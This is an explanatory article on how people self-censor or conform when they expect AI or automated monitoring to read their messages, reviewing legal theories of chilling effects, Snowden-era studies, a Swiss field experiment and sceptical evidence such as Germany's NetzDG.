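# Self-censorship in anticipation of AI monitoring, and its political consequences

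## What self-censorship toward AI means

People self-censor toward AI when they withhold or alter lawful expression because they expect software to read, score or report it. For example, an employee might type a complaint about her manager into the company's chat program, remember that the company scans messages for signs of "risk", and delete the complaint before sending it. Nobody ordered her to delete it. The people who might have acted on the complaint will not hear of it, even if the software does not scan drafts and no manager has ever opened its reports.

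Workers, students, social media users and citizens all face some version of this choice, because software now does reading that once needed a person. A language model can process every message that a large company produces, while a supervisor can read only a few dozen conversations a day. *AI monitoring* means the automated collection and interpretation of what people say or do, whether or not a person ever reads the result. *AI assessment* is the narrower practice of automatically scoring people or their work for a decision such as hiring, grading or discipline. Communication researchers also use the term *dataveillance*, which Festic, Büchi and colleagues define in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026) as the automated, continuous and unspecific collection, retention and analysis of digital traces. "Unspecific" means that the collection targets no one in particular, so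 nobody can count on escaping it.

Self-censorship matters politically when many people make the employee's choice at once. If the members of a firm, school or government hold back in advance, the institution gets obedience without having to demand it, but it also loses track of what they think.

### What counts as self-censorship

The political psychologist Daniel Bar-Tal defined self-censorship in 2017 as intentionally and voluntarily withholding information from others when no formal obstacle prevents sharing it. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney cites that definition as typical of the field in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022). It covers an employee who deletes a complaint but not one who rewrites it as a mild suggestion, so a usable definition must also include altered expression.

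In censorship by others, someone other than the speaker makes the decision, as when a filter blocks the employee's message or a moderator removes it. This usually leaves a trace, such as a log entry, an error notice or a rule to appeal against. In self-censorship, the speaker makes the decision and leaves almost no trace. The two often work together. When a company visibly disciplines one person over a message, other employees learn that they could be disciplined too, and may hold back what they would have written.

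Self-censorship does not include the deterrence of real wrongdoing. An employee who decides not to send a threat, or not to mail customer records to a competitor, because software may be scanning her messages has changed her behaviour in the way the software is meant to achieve. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, called this "benign deterrence" and distinguished it from the "invidious chilling" of activity that the constitution protects. A *chilling effect*, in the sense lawyers took from that work, is the deterrence of lawful speech or conduct by fear of its possible consequences. Benign deterrence and chilling can look identical from outside. A firm that counts a third fewer angry messages after installing a scanner cannot tell from the count whether employees are sending fewer threats or fewer complaints.

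The word "lawful" causes a problem in states that make criticism of their leaders a crime. Keeping quiet about those leaders would count as obeying the law rather than as self-censorship, so the concept would not apply where people need it most. For such states, the sensible test is whether international human rights law protects the speech, even if local law forbids it.

### Five responses to expected monitoring

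Instead of deleting the complaint, the employee might soften it, changing "he lies about our hours" to "there may be some confusion about hours". According to the abstract of the legal scholar Helen Norton's *Fear and Free Speech* (2025), carried by LexBlog, speakers who fear punishment by the government often express themselves less or express themselves differently. Both responses appear in a 2018 survey of over 2,200 American social media users, taken a few months after the news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from Facebook profiles. Penney's *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* (2025) reports that some 42 per cent said they had changed what they did on Facebook because of the scandal; 25 per cent said they censored their own posts, 19 per cent that they posted less, and 10 per cent that they had deleted or deactivated their accounts. The numbers are probably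 inflated, because people were describing their own behaviour in answer to a question about a scandal, but the answers suggest that people responded in different ways.

Conforming goes further than softening, because it produces speech that would not otherwise exist. The employee has heard that the software rates "sentiment", so she adds a cheerful line about the team to every message. A job applicant copies phrases from the advertisement into a CV, expecting a program to look for them. Kaminski and Witnov's *The Conforming Effect* (2015), a legal article that draws on social psychology, argues that surveillance pushes people toward what they take to be their group's norms, even when they don't realise it. Penney has since developed a general theory of chilling effects based on conformity. If they are right, some of this behaviour falls outside Bar-Tal's definition, which requires intention.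 A better term is *anticipatory compliance*, which includes self-censorship and means doing what one thinks an authority wants before it asks or punishes.

People can also say the same thing somewhere else. The employee phones her colleague, uses a private messaging app, or waits to talk in the stairwell. A review of the field by Festic and colleagues includes a study of this kind, in which Rosso and colleagues tracked weekly traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy, from 2012 to 2015. Traffic jumped in June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). People who switch channels still say what they wanted to say, but to a different audience, so a complaint made in the stairwell does not reach the personnel department.

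Finally, some people resist or do the opposite when they feel their freedom is threatened. Psychologists call this urge *reactance*. The employee might word her complaint more strongly than she planned and copy in her union. Festic and colleagues also cite Mak and colleagues' two-wave survey of 504 people in Hong Kong, conducted before and after the national security law took effect. It detected no direct chilling of expression. Opponents of the government feared the law more, and this fear was associated with tighter control of their privacy and *more* political engagement on Facebook. The survey cannot establish that fear caused the engagement, but it is a reason not to assume that fearful people will stay silent.

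Silence, softening and deliberate conforming all count as self-censorship. Moving to another channel counts only to the extent that it cuts off people the speaker wanted to reach. Resistance is the opposite of self-censorship. A study that counts posts will detect silence but miss deliberate conforming, such as a cheerful comment about the team that someone writes because an AI may read it.

### How a monitoring system works, and where it errs

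An AI monitoring system first records something, such as a chat message, the audio of a call, keystrokes or a face on camera. Software then converts the recording into data it can sort by transcribing speech, matching the face against stored photographs, or inferring a property such as topic, mood or intent from the words. It assigns a score, such as 0.83 for "likely harassment", and flags the recording if the score passes a threshold that someone chose. The consequence may be nothing at all, or it may be an entry in a file, a talk with a manager, a locked account or a visit from the police.

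The case of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist in New York, illustrates the whole sequence. On 6 August 2020, a clear photograph of his face appeared on his public Instagram account. The next morning, dozens of police officers surrounded his apartment over his alleged use of a megaphone at a protest months earlier. Video showed officers with a facial identification report that contained an Instagram photograph of him, and the police later confirmed that they had used facial recognition in the investigation. The charges were dismissed. According to *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Ingram has since toned down his campaigning and turned down work. The software seems to have identified the right man, and the chilling effect came from the final step, when people decided what to do with the match.

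More often, people worry about a *false positive*, in which a system flags innocent speech or conduct as a violation. The error can arise at any stage. Someone else may have been using the employee's account, the transcription may have dropped a "not", or the model may have mistaken a quoted insult for the speaker's own. The firm may have set a low threshold for flagging because it feared missing violations, and a human reviewer with four hundred flags to clear by evening may have upheld the mistake.

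Even accurate software produces many false positives when real violations are rare. Suppose staff send 100,000 messages in a week and 100 of them break a rule. If the software catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 99,900, it flags 999 messages that break no rule, and about 92 per cent of its flags are mistakes. If a better model cuts the rate of wrong flags to 0.1 per cent, there are still about 100 wrong flags against 90 right ones. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare.

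Schauer's theory of the chilling effect turns on mistakes of just this sort, though he was writing about courts. People who know that their conduct is lawful may still fear that a fallible legal process will punish them for it. The US Supreme Court had made a similar point in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case, when it warned that critics of officials would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone". Schauer regarded the whole matter as a branch of decision theory, and it is easy to write down in those terms. If speaking is worth *b* to the speaker and a penalty would cost *c*, a rational person speaks only when

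*b* > *p* × *c*

where *p* is the probability of the penalty. For an innocent message under AI monitoring, *p* is the chance of a wrong flag multiplied by the chance that a wrong flag leads to punishment. The complaint about hours would benefit the whole team, while *c* would fall on the employee alone, so even a small *p* may be enough to stop her.

Penney doubts that people reason like this. He points to many experiments in which people do not weigh costs and benefits as the theory assumes, and to evidence that most know little about the law that supposedly deters them. The employee also does not know the threshold or how often reviewers overrule the software, so her *p* is a guess based on a policy notice and a story about someone in accounts.

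### Why belief can matter more than observation

The standard image for this is the panopticon, a prison designed by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham in the 1780s. A ring of cells faces a central tower, where an inspector can see into every cell while blinds keep the inmates from seeing the inspector. The inspector cannot watch everyone at once, but because inmates cannot tell when they are being watched, each has a reason to behave as though they always are.

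Michel Foucault, the French philosopher, turned the design into a model of modern power in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). In his reading, an inmate who knows that someone could be looking at any moment polices himself even when no one is watching. Foucault saw the same mechanism in schools, barracks, hospitals and factories. A version of the idea is older than Bentham. Penney cites the historian Quentin Skinner on seventeenth-century English writers who held that the mere awareness of living under arbitrary power makes a person less free.

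Researchers therefore distinguish surveillance itself from *perceived surveillance*, the extent to which people believe they are being watched. Following the panopticon argument, Festic and colleagues treat whether surveillance takes place as secondary to whether people sense it. In the framework they use, news reports and everyday experiences online increase the *salience* of data collection, meaning how present the thought of observation is in a person's mind at a given moment. People then feel more watched and hold back legitimate communication. A secret programme therefore has no chilling effect until it leaks, but a whole department may censor itself because of a scanner that the company announced and never switched on.

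Surveillance can also be salient to people who do not believe they are being watched. In experiments on the "watching eye" effect, people who see a picture of eyes follow social norms more closely, although they know the picture cannot see them. Penney reports that later studies and a meta-analysis cast doubt on the effect in some settings, so it is weak evidence for any larger claim.

AI monitoring differs from Bentham's panopticon in what the watched person is unsure about. Bentham's inspector could look into only one cell at a time, so inmates didn't know whether he was watching them. Software can process everything, so an employee may be quite sure that a program has scanned her message but not know how the program assessed it or who will see the result.

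In 1975 the psychologists Gregory White and Philip Zimbardo tested the effects of threatened and actual surveillance separately. They asked people for their opinions on marijuana and independently varied whether they threatened to videotape the answers and send them to the FBI, and whether they actually taped them. One theory predicted that people who feel exposed would try to become less identifiable and so avoid giving opinions. Reactance theory predicted that they would assert their opinions and attack whoever threatened them. Hacking with Care's *The “chilling effects” of surveillance on freedom of speech* (2014), which reproduces the study's abstract, reports the conclusion that surveillance inhibited speech but increased disrespect for the government, so the same people might both keep quiet and become resentful.

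### Silence, conformity and false agreement

White and Zimbardo's subjects had a threat from the state to think about. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described how people can fall silent without such a threat in her 1974 theory of the *spiral of silence*. In her theory, people watch for signs of what the majority thinks, and those who believe they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes the majority look larger than it is, which leads more people to keep quiet.

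Fear of how friends and family will react is hard to distinguish in practice from fear of surveillance. Penney cites a 2014 Pew Research Center survey in which 86 per cent of respondents were willing to discuss the NSA revelations in person, while only 42 per cent of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about them. Those unwilling to post may have been worried about the NSA or about the reactions of people they knew.

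In 1988, Shoshana Zuboff, who studied offices and factories as they adopted computers, described *anticipatory conformity*, in which people who expect a system to expose what they do change their behavior beforehand to avoid sanctions. The idea assumes a gap between what people would have done and what they chose to do. Zuboff has since argued that inescapable data collection may gradually close that gap, until people adapt without deciding to. That would be much harder to test, since people could not report having held anything back.

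The economist Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) adds the case in which people say something false. Kuran calls this *preference falsification*, which means publicly stating a view other than the one privately held because of social or political pressure, and he uses it to explain, among other things, why regimes that look secure can fall suddenly. Preference falsification damages the record more than silence does. An employee who deletes her complaint leaves no record of her opinion, but if she then praises her manager in the chat, a program that scores sentiment will count her as content, and the next person to look at the figures will see no sign of a problem on the team.

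## The case that AI monitoring makes people conform

Lawyers who write about chilling effects have mostly focused on the deleted complaint. Penney thinks the cheerful comment about the team is at least as typical. In his account, people who sense that someone may be watching, and are unsure what the watcher wants, do what they think others would do in their place. Some go quiet, but many keep talking and become more cautious and more alike in what they say. If he is right, a country could be losing its unusual opinions even while its newspapers, meetings and comment threads stay busy.

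People who hold this view expect AI to make the problem worse, because it lets an institution examine everyone individually at little cost. Their theory is well developed, but their evidence is thinner, and most of it concerns surveillance in general.

### From fear of punishment to following norms

The older account comes from American constitutional law. In the decades after the Second World War, the US Supreme Court cited chilling effects when it struck down sweeping anti-Communist statutes, and the idea remained in use when states used such laws against the civil rights movement. Schauer developed the idea into a theory of how people weigh risks. Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, extended it to surveillance, where people may fear that someone will expose or misuse their information even if no court is involved.

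Penney reviews this history in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). He thinks both versions rely too heavily on deliberate choice. He accepts that deterrence sometimes works this way, but only under conditions that ordinary laws seldom meet, such as a penalty that people expect to be swift and almost certain. People also hold back when they face no penalty. An airline passenger who notices a stranger reading over her shoulder may shift in her seat to hide the page, though she doesn't fear prosecution.

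To explain such cases, Penney turns to social psychology. In the 1930s Muzafer Sherif, one of the field's founders, showed people a stationary point of light in a dark room, where it appears to move, and asked them how far it had moved. People tested alone gave widely differing answers. When they answered aloud in groups of three, they settled on much the same distance, and they kept to it when Sherif later tested them alone, apparently because they had come to believe it.

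Psychologists give two reasons for this kind of conformity. People want to be right and treat what others do as evidence, and they want to avoid disapproval. Both could affect the employee whose company scans messages for "risk". She doesn't know what the software counts as risk, so she looks at her colleagues' upbeat messages and writes something upbeat herself, even though nobody has threatened her. She may be using their messages as a guide to what the company allows, or she may not want to stand out.

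Penney therefore defines a chilling effect as an act of conformity or compliance with the social norms of a situation, and treats legal and privacy harms as "secondary considerations". On this view, removing a penalty might not restore speech, as it should if fear of the penalty were what silenced people. If uncertainty and observation are enough to make people conform, a company could promise never to discipline anyone over a chat message and its employees would still write bland ones. Penney's theory also implies that monitoring will most affect people whose views differ from what they take to be the norm, since everyone else is already saying what the norm allows.

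Penney told Hendrix that people follow the norms of the group they identify with, so members of an online group that prizes abuse may become more abusive when they feel watched. He thinks the result could be groupthink in the mainstream alongside pockets of extremism. The theory's breadth is also a weakness. If silence, politeness and trolling can all count as conformity, the theory will fit almost any behaviour unless researchers find out beforehand which norm people had in mind.

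Penney names four things that strengthen a chilling effect: observation, uncertainty, a threat aimed at a particular person, and the power of whoever makes it. A vague statute involves some uncertainty but little else, so he expects its effect to be weak. He contrasts this with immigration agents in the United States who tell protesters that they are now in a database. The remark could deter a protester even if the database did not exist, because she would still learn that a powerful agency had noticed her personally and would have to guess what would follow.

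Sceptics have asked why, if surveillance is so chilling, people argue about politics as much as ever. The law professor Eric Posner raised this objection in June 2013, soon after Snowden's first leaks, and saw no sign that Americans had become less politically active over the previous 12 years. Penney answers that the amount of speech is the wrong thing to measure, because people who conform still speak. This fits his theory, but it requires him to show that the content of speech has changed, and most available studies instead measure how much people read, search or are willing to say.

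### How a sense of being watched inhibits speech

In the summer of 2020 the US president signed an order suspending the renewal of temporary work visas. A graduate student wrote on Twitter that they had wanted to comment on the news but had not, because they would soon need to renew their own visa. *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance*, by Büchi, Festic and Latzer, opens with this case and then explains how such a decision comes about.

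A scandal in the news, or an advertisement clearly based on last week's searches, reminds people of data collection and makes them feel more watched. They then think a post or search is more likely to have bad consequences for them, so posting or searching seems like a worse idea. This weakens their intention to do either, and they post and search less.

Büchi and colleagues take the later steps from the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour. In that theory, a person's intention to act depends on their attitude to the action, what they think others expect, and whether they feel able to carry it out. Büchi and colleagues argue that surveillance affects intentions mainly through attitude.

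Their mechanism is therefore closer to Schauer's than to Penney's. The student's estimate of the probability of harm went up, so the comment was no longer worth the risk. Büchi and colleagues add that the estimate may be only a vague impression, which answers part of Penney's complaint about rational choice. But the two theories suggest different remedies. A believable assurance that nothing will happen to them should help people who are reacting to a perceived risk, while people who are following a norm would need to see others speaking freely.

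*The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) draws on a survey of 898 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. Overall, people who noticed data collection more in their daily lives, and people who expected worse consequences from what they did online, reported holding back more. A single survey cannot show which came first, since cautious people may be quicker to notice data collection.

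One result from the same survey fits poorly with a conformity theory. If norms drive the effect, people who think their friends expect them to post and comment should be harder to deter, but Daoust-Braun and colleagues found no sign that they were. The test is indirect, however, because a person can feel obliged to comment on a friend's holiday photographs and still believe that nobody should mention politics.

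Büchi and colleagues report a survey of 1,202 Swiss internet users from late 2018 and early 2019, in which about 45 per cent agreed that they did not always share their opinions online because the data could harm them. Twenty per cent said the same about looking up certain topics. They also cite a 2014 Norwegian survey in which 26 per cent said they had decided against signing an online petition because they were unsure how the data would be used. The Swiss questions named the reason as well as the behaviour, so people who kept quiet for several reasons may have agreed too readily with the one suggested.

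To get from individuals to a whole society, Büchi and colleagues suggest that the effects of successive scandals add up. After each one, people communicate much less freely for a while and then mostly recover. If the recovery is never quite complete, the normal level of free communication sinks:

new baseline = old baseline − (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)

where each *u* is the part of one drop that people never make up. Suppose the level starts at 100, and each scandal takes away 20 points, of which 18 come back. After ten scandals the baseline is 80, although no single scandal left a loss that anyone would notice. Scandals in quick succession do more harm, because the next arrives before people have recovered from the last.

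These numbers are invented, and the model itself is a hypothesis. Büchi and colleagues borrow it loosely from research on how emotional arousal carries over from one event to the next and on how repeated activity changes neurons. The analogies make a lasting decline conceivable but are not evidence that one has happened. Büchi and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the surge of interest in privacy after the Snowden leaks soon passed, and they think good regulation could turn the trend upwards.

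### What cheap scrutiny adds

An institution that pays people to read messages has to choose whose messages to read, so most employees or citizens can assume that nobody is reading theirs. Automation makes that assumption much less safe. Büchi and colleagues point out that it lowers the cost of watching each additional person and works remotely, continuously and out of sight, which makes it worthwhile for companies and governments to collect data on people they do not suspect of anything. Language models have since made it cheap to interpret what people write, and not only to store it.

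The effect on a person who weighs risks is easy to work out from Schauer's theory. The probability of a penalty, *p*, also depends on whether anyone reads the message at all:

*p* = chance that someone reads the message × chance that the reader flags it × chance that a flag leads to a penalty

If a supervisor reads 50 of the 20,000 messages that a company's staff send each day, each message has a 1 in 400 chance of being read. Software reads them all, so *p* rises 400-fold if nothing else changes. That probably won't hold, because the company has no more managers than before to handle far more flags, and the average flag may then lead to nothing. But managers' time is no longer a limit if the software also imposes the penalty, for instance by locking an account or lowering a performance score.

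Penney's theory gives further reasons for concern, because AI can observe everyone, few people know how it weighs their words, and it can respond to each person separately. The last point matters most to him. "The greater the personalization, the greater the chill", he told Hendrix. His 2022 article considers what the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett call "microdirectives", highly specific legal instructions that a machine enforces. A warning that appears as an employee types, saying that a particular sentence may break a rule against "unprofessional language", is harder to ignore than the general rule. Penney expects such instructions to remind people of the relevant norm and to deter violations, because enforcement would be swift and almost certain.

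But a precise instruction could also make people conform less, because it reduces uncertainty, which is one of the four causes of conformity in his theory. An employee who knows exactly which sentence is a problem also knows that the rest of her message is safe. Whether she becomes freer or more timid would depend on how many instructions she gets, how narrow they are and whether she trusts the system to leave everything else alone.

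Büchi and colleagues cite research indicating that people are more susceptible to chilling effects when they think a human, or something that resembles one, is watching them. A silent filter might therefore inhibit people less than a supervisor would, even if it scans far more of what they write.

Penney has become more definite about the danger. In November 2026, he argued in testimony that AI was making human rights abuses easier and activism harder, according to *Jon Penney* (2026), a page from Citizen Lab, the Toronto research group where he is a senior fellow. He may be right, but the main studies behind his theory measured reactions to surveillance and data collection in general. The claim that AI makes those reactions stronger depends on the reasoning above.

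### Page views and searches after Snowden

Penney recalls in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* that when the first Snowden stories appeared in June 2013, he saw a chance to study chilling effects without designing a laboratory experiment, because millions of people had learned at the same time that the NSA might be watching them.

Penney chose Wikipedia, where anyone can read about terrorism lawfully and without an account. His 2016 study, summarised by Festic and colleagues, followed 48 privacy-sensitive articles on subjects including al-Qaeda, Iraq and nationalism, with more than 81 million page views in all. He used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before an event and then checks whether the level or direction changed when the event occurred. Views fell immediately and by a statistically significant amount. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026)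 reports that they dropped in both the short and the long term. Penney was later an unpaid expert witness for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, in its lawsuit against the NSA.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker asked a similar question about Google. Their 2017 paper used 523,340 Google Trends observations from 41 countries. Google Trends tracks the relative popularity of searches. They compared neutral terms with terms that would embarrass people or might get them into trouble with the US government. In a passage that Penney quotes, they estimated that "high government trouble" searches fell by roughly 4 per cent. The terms that people thought risky included "explosion", "chemical spill" and "tuberculosis".

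Searches on personally sensitive subjects fell too, and Büchi and colleagues give "herpes" and "atheism" as examples. An intelligence agency has no reason to punish someone for looking up herpes, so fear of the law explains the fall poorly. Penney's theory explains it better, since people who feel watched avoid whatever might look odd or shameful. Solove's version explains it too, because people may have feared that their searches would leak.

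Both studies measured what people did, on a scale no experiment could match. But they counted page views and searches without following individuals. A 4 per cent fall could mean that a few people stopped searching altogether or that many searched slightly less. Some may have gone elsewhere, as the jump in DuckDuckGo's traffic suggests. And because the leaks reached everybody at once, there was no randomly assigned control group. Other news that summer may have made people more or less interested in reading about terrorism.

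In *The Chilling Effects of Dobbs* (2025), Penney, Citron and Shore Ingber applied the same method to period-tracking apps. After the US Supreme Court's 2022 *Dobbs* decision ended the constitutional right to abortion, news reports warned that data from these apps could expose users. They found that Wikipedia views and Google searches about the apps fell after the coverage, and concluded that fear is keeping people from information about their reproductive health. That may be so, but the data do not show whether women stopped using the apps, and someone can lose interest in reading about an app she still uses every day.

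These counts can't show that people moved towards a norm, but an experiment that the communication scholar Elizabeth Stoycheff reported in 2016 comes closer. She showed 255 Americans a Facebook post about US airstrikes on the Islamic State, after reminding some of them that their online activity might be monitored. Büchi and colleagues report that people who had seen the reminder and held views outside the mainstream were especially likely to keep their opinions to themselves. This is the pattern Penney's theory requires, because the reminder's effect depended on where people thought the majority stood.

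A 2024 survey of 484 users of X in Turkey, by Oz and Yanik, points the other way. People who felt more watched by the government were less willing to speak out, but it made no difference whether they thought most people agreed with them. Where people have good reason to fear the state, that fear may silence them even without pressure to conform.

### An experiment with 827 Swiss internet users

Festic and colleagues tried to avoid the weaknesses of both kinds of study by running a randomised experiment in people's everyday surroundings. Over six weeks in September and October 2023, they sent 19 prompts to members of an internet panel in German-speaking Switzerland. They analysed the answers of the 827 people who completed at least 12 prompts, a group that closely matched the region's internet users in age, gender and education. Participants believed they were taking part in a study of online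 news.

Each prompt began with a notification and a short news article on a sensitive subject, such as online dating or health apps. The study randomised each prompt separately for each person, with a 70 per cent chance that the notification and article would mention dataveillance. In one pair of articles, the control version reported a new abortion ban in some US states. The treatment version reported that women were deleting period-tracking apps for fear that the data could be used in connection with the ban.

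Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would feel sharing their opinion on the subject online. They also said whether they felt comfortable searching for information about it, and those who said yes had to search and paste in a link to what they found. On some subjects they were also asked a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against Covid, and could reply that they did not feel comfortable answering it online.

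Comfort with sharing opinions fell by 0.17 points on the five-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.21) when the material mentioned dataveillance. The odds ratio was 0.87 for searching and 0.77 for disclosing personal information. An odds ratio compares the odds of feeling comfortable with and without the treatment, and a value below 1 means that they fell. For example, if 60 per cent of people would otherwise feel comfortable searching and 90 per cent would otherwise answer the personal question, these ratios would lower the figures to about 57 and 87 per cent.

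The effects are small, as Festic and colleagues acknowledge. On the opinion scale, women scored 0.36 points lower than men regardless of what they had read, a gap about twice the size of the treatment effect. The estimates also imply that reactions varied, from a fall of around half a point for the most sensitive participants to a rise of up to 0.17 for others. Festic and colleagues call such a rise a "warming effect" and think reactance may explain it. They found no consistent evidence that age, gender or education made people more susceptible to the chilling effect.

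The evidence is weakest for the proposed cause, the feeling of being watched. The treatment raised participants' sense of dataveillance by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, while their comfort with sharing opinions changed about four times as much. Either the questions measured that feeling too crudely, or the articles put people off in some other way. The article about period-tracking apps, for instance, gave readers a specific reason to be careful with that subject. Festic and colleagues concede that some of the reticence they measured may have been a sensible response to risk. They also left out two of the 19 subjects, on which the treatment had not raised the sense of dataveillance, so the results apply only to the subjects on which it did.

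Much of the experiment measured how comfortable participants felt rather than what they did. It did not count the posts they wrote or abandoned, and a person who feels 0.17 points less comfortable may post anyway. The search task came closest to measuring behavior because it required a link. The personal questions recorded whether participants actually answered, but they were answering a university that many of them trusted. The experiment also did not test conformity, since it could detect people holding back but not people adopting the majority's opinion.

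Festic and colleagues believe that their figures understate the problem. In the spring of 2024 they held focus groups with 33 of the participants, some of whom said they restrained themselves more in daily life than in the study. The participants had by then seen their own results, which may have influenced their answers. A better argument is that everyone in the experiment already lived with constant data collection. The experiment could therefore measure only the effect of one more reminder, and it had no comparison group of people who had never felt watched.

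All the effects described so far are within-person effects. They compare the same person on days when she reads about dataveillance and days when she does not, so her general level of caution cancels out. Because the days were assigned at random, the difference can be attributed to what she read. A between-person effect compares different people, such as someone who received 16 treatment articles and someone who received 10. If reminders have a lasting effect, as Büchi and colleagues suppose, the person who received more of them should be less comfortable on average.

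In the three between-person tests, people who had seen more treatment articles were less comfortable searching for information, but their comfort with sharing opinions and disclosing personal information did not differ to a statistically significant degree. Festic and colleagues conclude that chilling effects are mainly momentary reactions that do not necessarily become stable habits.

However, the design made a lasting effect hard to detect. Everyone had the same 70 per cent chance of receiving a treatment article at each prompt, so most people who completed all 19 prompts would have received between 11 and 15, and differences in exposure that small make its effect hard to measure. Seeing the treatment every time rather than never was estimated to lower opinion sharing by 0.42 points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.9 to a rise of about 0.1. That range includes no effect,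 the momentary fall of 0.17 and a fall several times larger.

Over the six weeks, participants felt increasingly watched and became less willing to answer personal questions. But their comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points between the first prompt and the last. The theory of accumulating shocks would predict that repeated reminders steadily reduce this comfort, and they did not, though participants may have got used to the researchers.

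## The case that the effect is small, brief or worth its cost

The small effects in the Swiss experiment are weak evidence that monitoring makes whole societies conform. A sceptic can also argue that the effect is small and soon wears off, that surveys exaggerate it, or that monitoring is meant to cause some of the silence. These claims are independent, so someone who trusts the surveys may still believe that a scanner that prevents harassment is worth having even if it deters some complaints.

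### Small effects that may fade

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) came into effect in January 2018 for social media platforms with more than two million users in the country. Platforms had to delete plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and decide harder cases within seven days. Those that systematically failed to do so could be fined up to 50 million euros. Critics expected platforms to delete too much, and Techdirt's *Facebook Moderation Ramps Up In Germany And Everything Keeps Getting Worse* quotes a German internet lawyer, a longtime opponent of the law, who thought it had made people more careful about what they wrote.

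Maaß, Wortelker and Rott (2024) looked for signs of self-censorship on ten public Facebook pages run by German parties and media outlets. They compared more than 33,000 posts and 7 million comments from before and after the law took effect, expecting self-censorship to lead to fewer comments or a milder tone. According to Festic and colleagues' summary, the share of comments deleted per post rose slightly in the first two months, but neither the number of comments nor their tone gave any further sign of self-censorship.

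This is the largest null result in the field, though it has limits. People who comment on a political party's public page are probably bolder than most. The totals would also not show a change in who was commenting. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz found in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (2024) that use of the platforms covered by NetzDG increased, so newcomers could have replaced people who had stopped writing. The law also required platforms only to act on complaints, not to search for illegal posts, so a user whose readers agreed with her had little to fear, unlike an employee whose company scans every message.

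In *Is knowledge power?*, Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) tested whether making people think about data collection inhibits them. They taught some of 500 Austrian students, most of them women, facts about data collection or ways to protect their privacy. None of the lessons significantly affected what the students did, and those who learned the facts experienced weaker chilling effects over time. According to Daoust-Braun and colleagues, this reduction was self-reported and concerned political topics. The reduction fits Penney's view that uncertainty makes people cautious, since students who know what companies collect have less to guess about.

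However, the experiment was too small to rule out an effect like the Swiss one. Judging by the spread of answers in the Swiss data, the 0.17-point fall in comfort with sharing opinions was about 0.13 standard deviations. An experiment that compares separate groups would need roughly 900 people in each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of that size. Festic and colleagues could detect it because they collected many answers from each person and compared them with one another.

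Information does not always reassure people. In *Sharing is Daring*, Hermstrüwer and Dickert (2017) concluded from an experiment that prominent privacy notices and consent options can trigger the effects that privacy law is meant to curb. One possible explanation is that a consent notice appears just as a student is deciding what to share, whereas she may not be thinking about a lesson on data collection when she writes a post.

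*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015) provides the best evidence that reactions fade. It tracked what Americans searched for, read and installed between May 2013 and January 2014. After the first reports about PRISM, one of the NSA programmes that Snowden exposed, views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose by 23 per cent but returned to normal by the second week. Views of the article on surveillance rose by 75 per cent and took until the fifth week to return to normal. Use of Tor, a system that hides people's location and browsing habits, grew by up to 10 per cent, but only in weeks three to five.

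Only visits to Microsoft's privacy statement stayed above their earlier level for all 30 weeks, though Preibusch could not exclude a seasonal cause. Overall, people lost interest even though news coverage did not noticeably decline over the same period. If attention fades even when the reminders continue, Büchi and colleagues' theory of accumulating shocks looks less plausible, because it depends on each new scandal making people feel watched again. In *Temporal Dynamics of Chilling Effects of Dataveillance*, a preliminary report on the Swiss experiment, Odermatt, Kappeler and colleagues (2024) also suggest that people may recover quickly, which would partly explain why participants became more comfortable voicing opinions over the six weeks.

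Preibusch measured interest in privacy, which faded within weeks of the Snowden leaks. This is different from avoiding risky subjects. Someone may tire of reading about the NSA within a fortnight and still not look up al-Qaeda a year later. Penney's Wikipedia study did find a long-term fall in views of terrorism-related articles, but the longer such a fall lasts, the harder it is to attribute to the leaks. Avoidance may therefore have lasted longer than interest in privacy, though it is unclear how long.

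Defenders of the chilling-effects view can reasonably reply that a small average effect can hide a serious loss. In a company whose staff send 20,000 messages a day, ten employees might know that someone falsified a safety test, and each might decide not to send the one message that would have mentioned it. The number of messages would fall by 0.05 per cent, which nobody would notice, but the company would lose every warning it would have had. The Hong Kong survey gives a real example of uneven effects, since the government's opponents feared the new law more than other respondents did.

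They can also argue that one more reminder of surveillance will change little for someone who stopped discussing politics online years ago. Penney made a similar point when he told Hendrix in an interview that the sense of surveillance is shaping "the baseline of how we live".

That explanation may be true, but it is risky to rely on because it could explain away any null result. To test it, researchers would have to remove monitoring. If a company credibly switched off its scanner in half its offices and people there began raising problems that colleagues elsewhere did not, that would suggest the scanner had been keeping them quiet. If nothing changed after several months, either the scanner had never mattered much or people had become cautious out of habit and stayed that way after it was switched off.

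### Why surveys may overstate it

Surveys give much more alarming figures than experiments do. In August 2025, 65 per cent of 813 people surveyed in the United States for the Freedom Forum, which promotes free expression, said they were afraid to speak freely. *Fear of Speaking Out Online* (Calvert, 2025) reports that the reasons they gave most often were fear of violence (42 per cent), tension with family and friends (37 per cent) and how others would see them (33 per cent). Asked about government punishment or retaliation, 27 per cent said the prospect made them afraid to post controversial thoughts online.

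A sceptic would point out that the 65 per cent would include a person who avoids politics at dinner to keep the peace with her brother. She is not reacting to software, and she would still be counted if every monitoring system disappeared.

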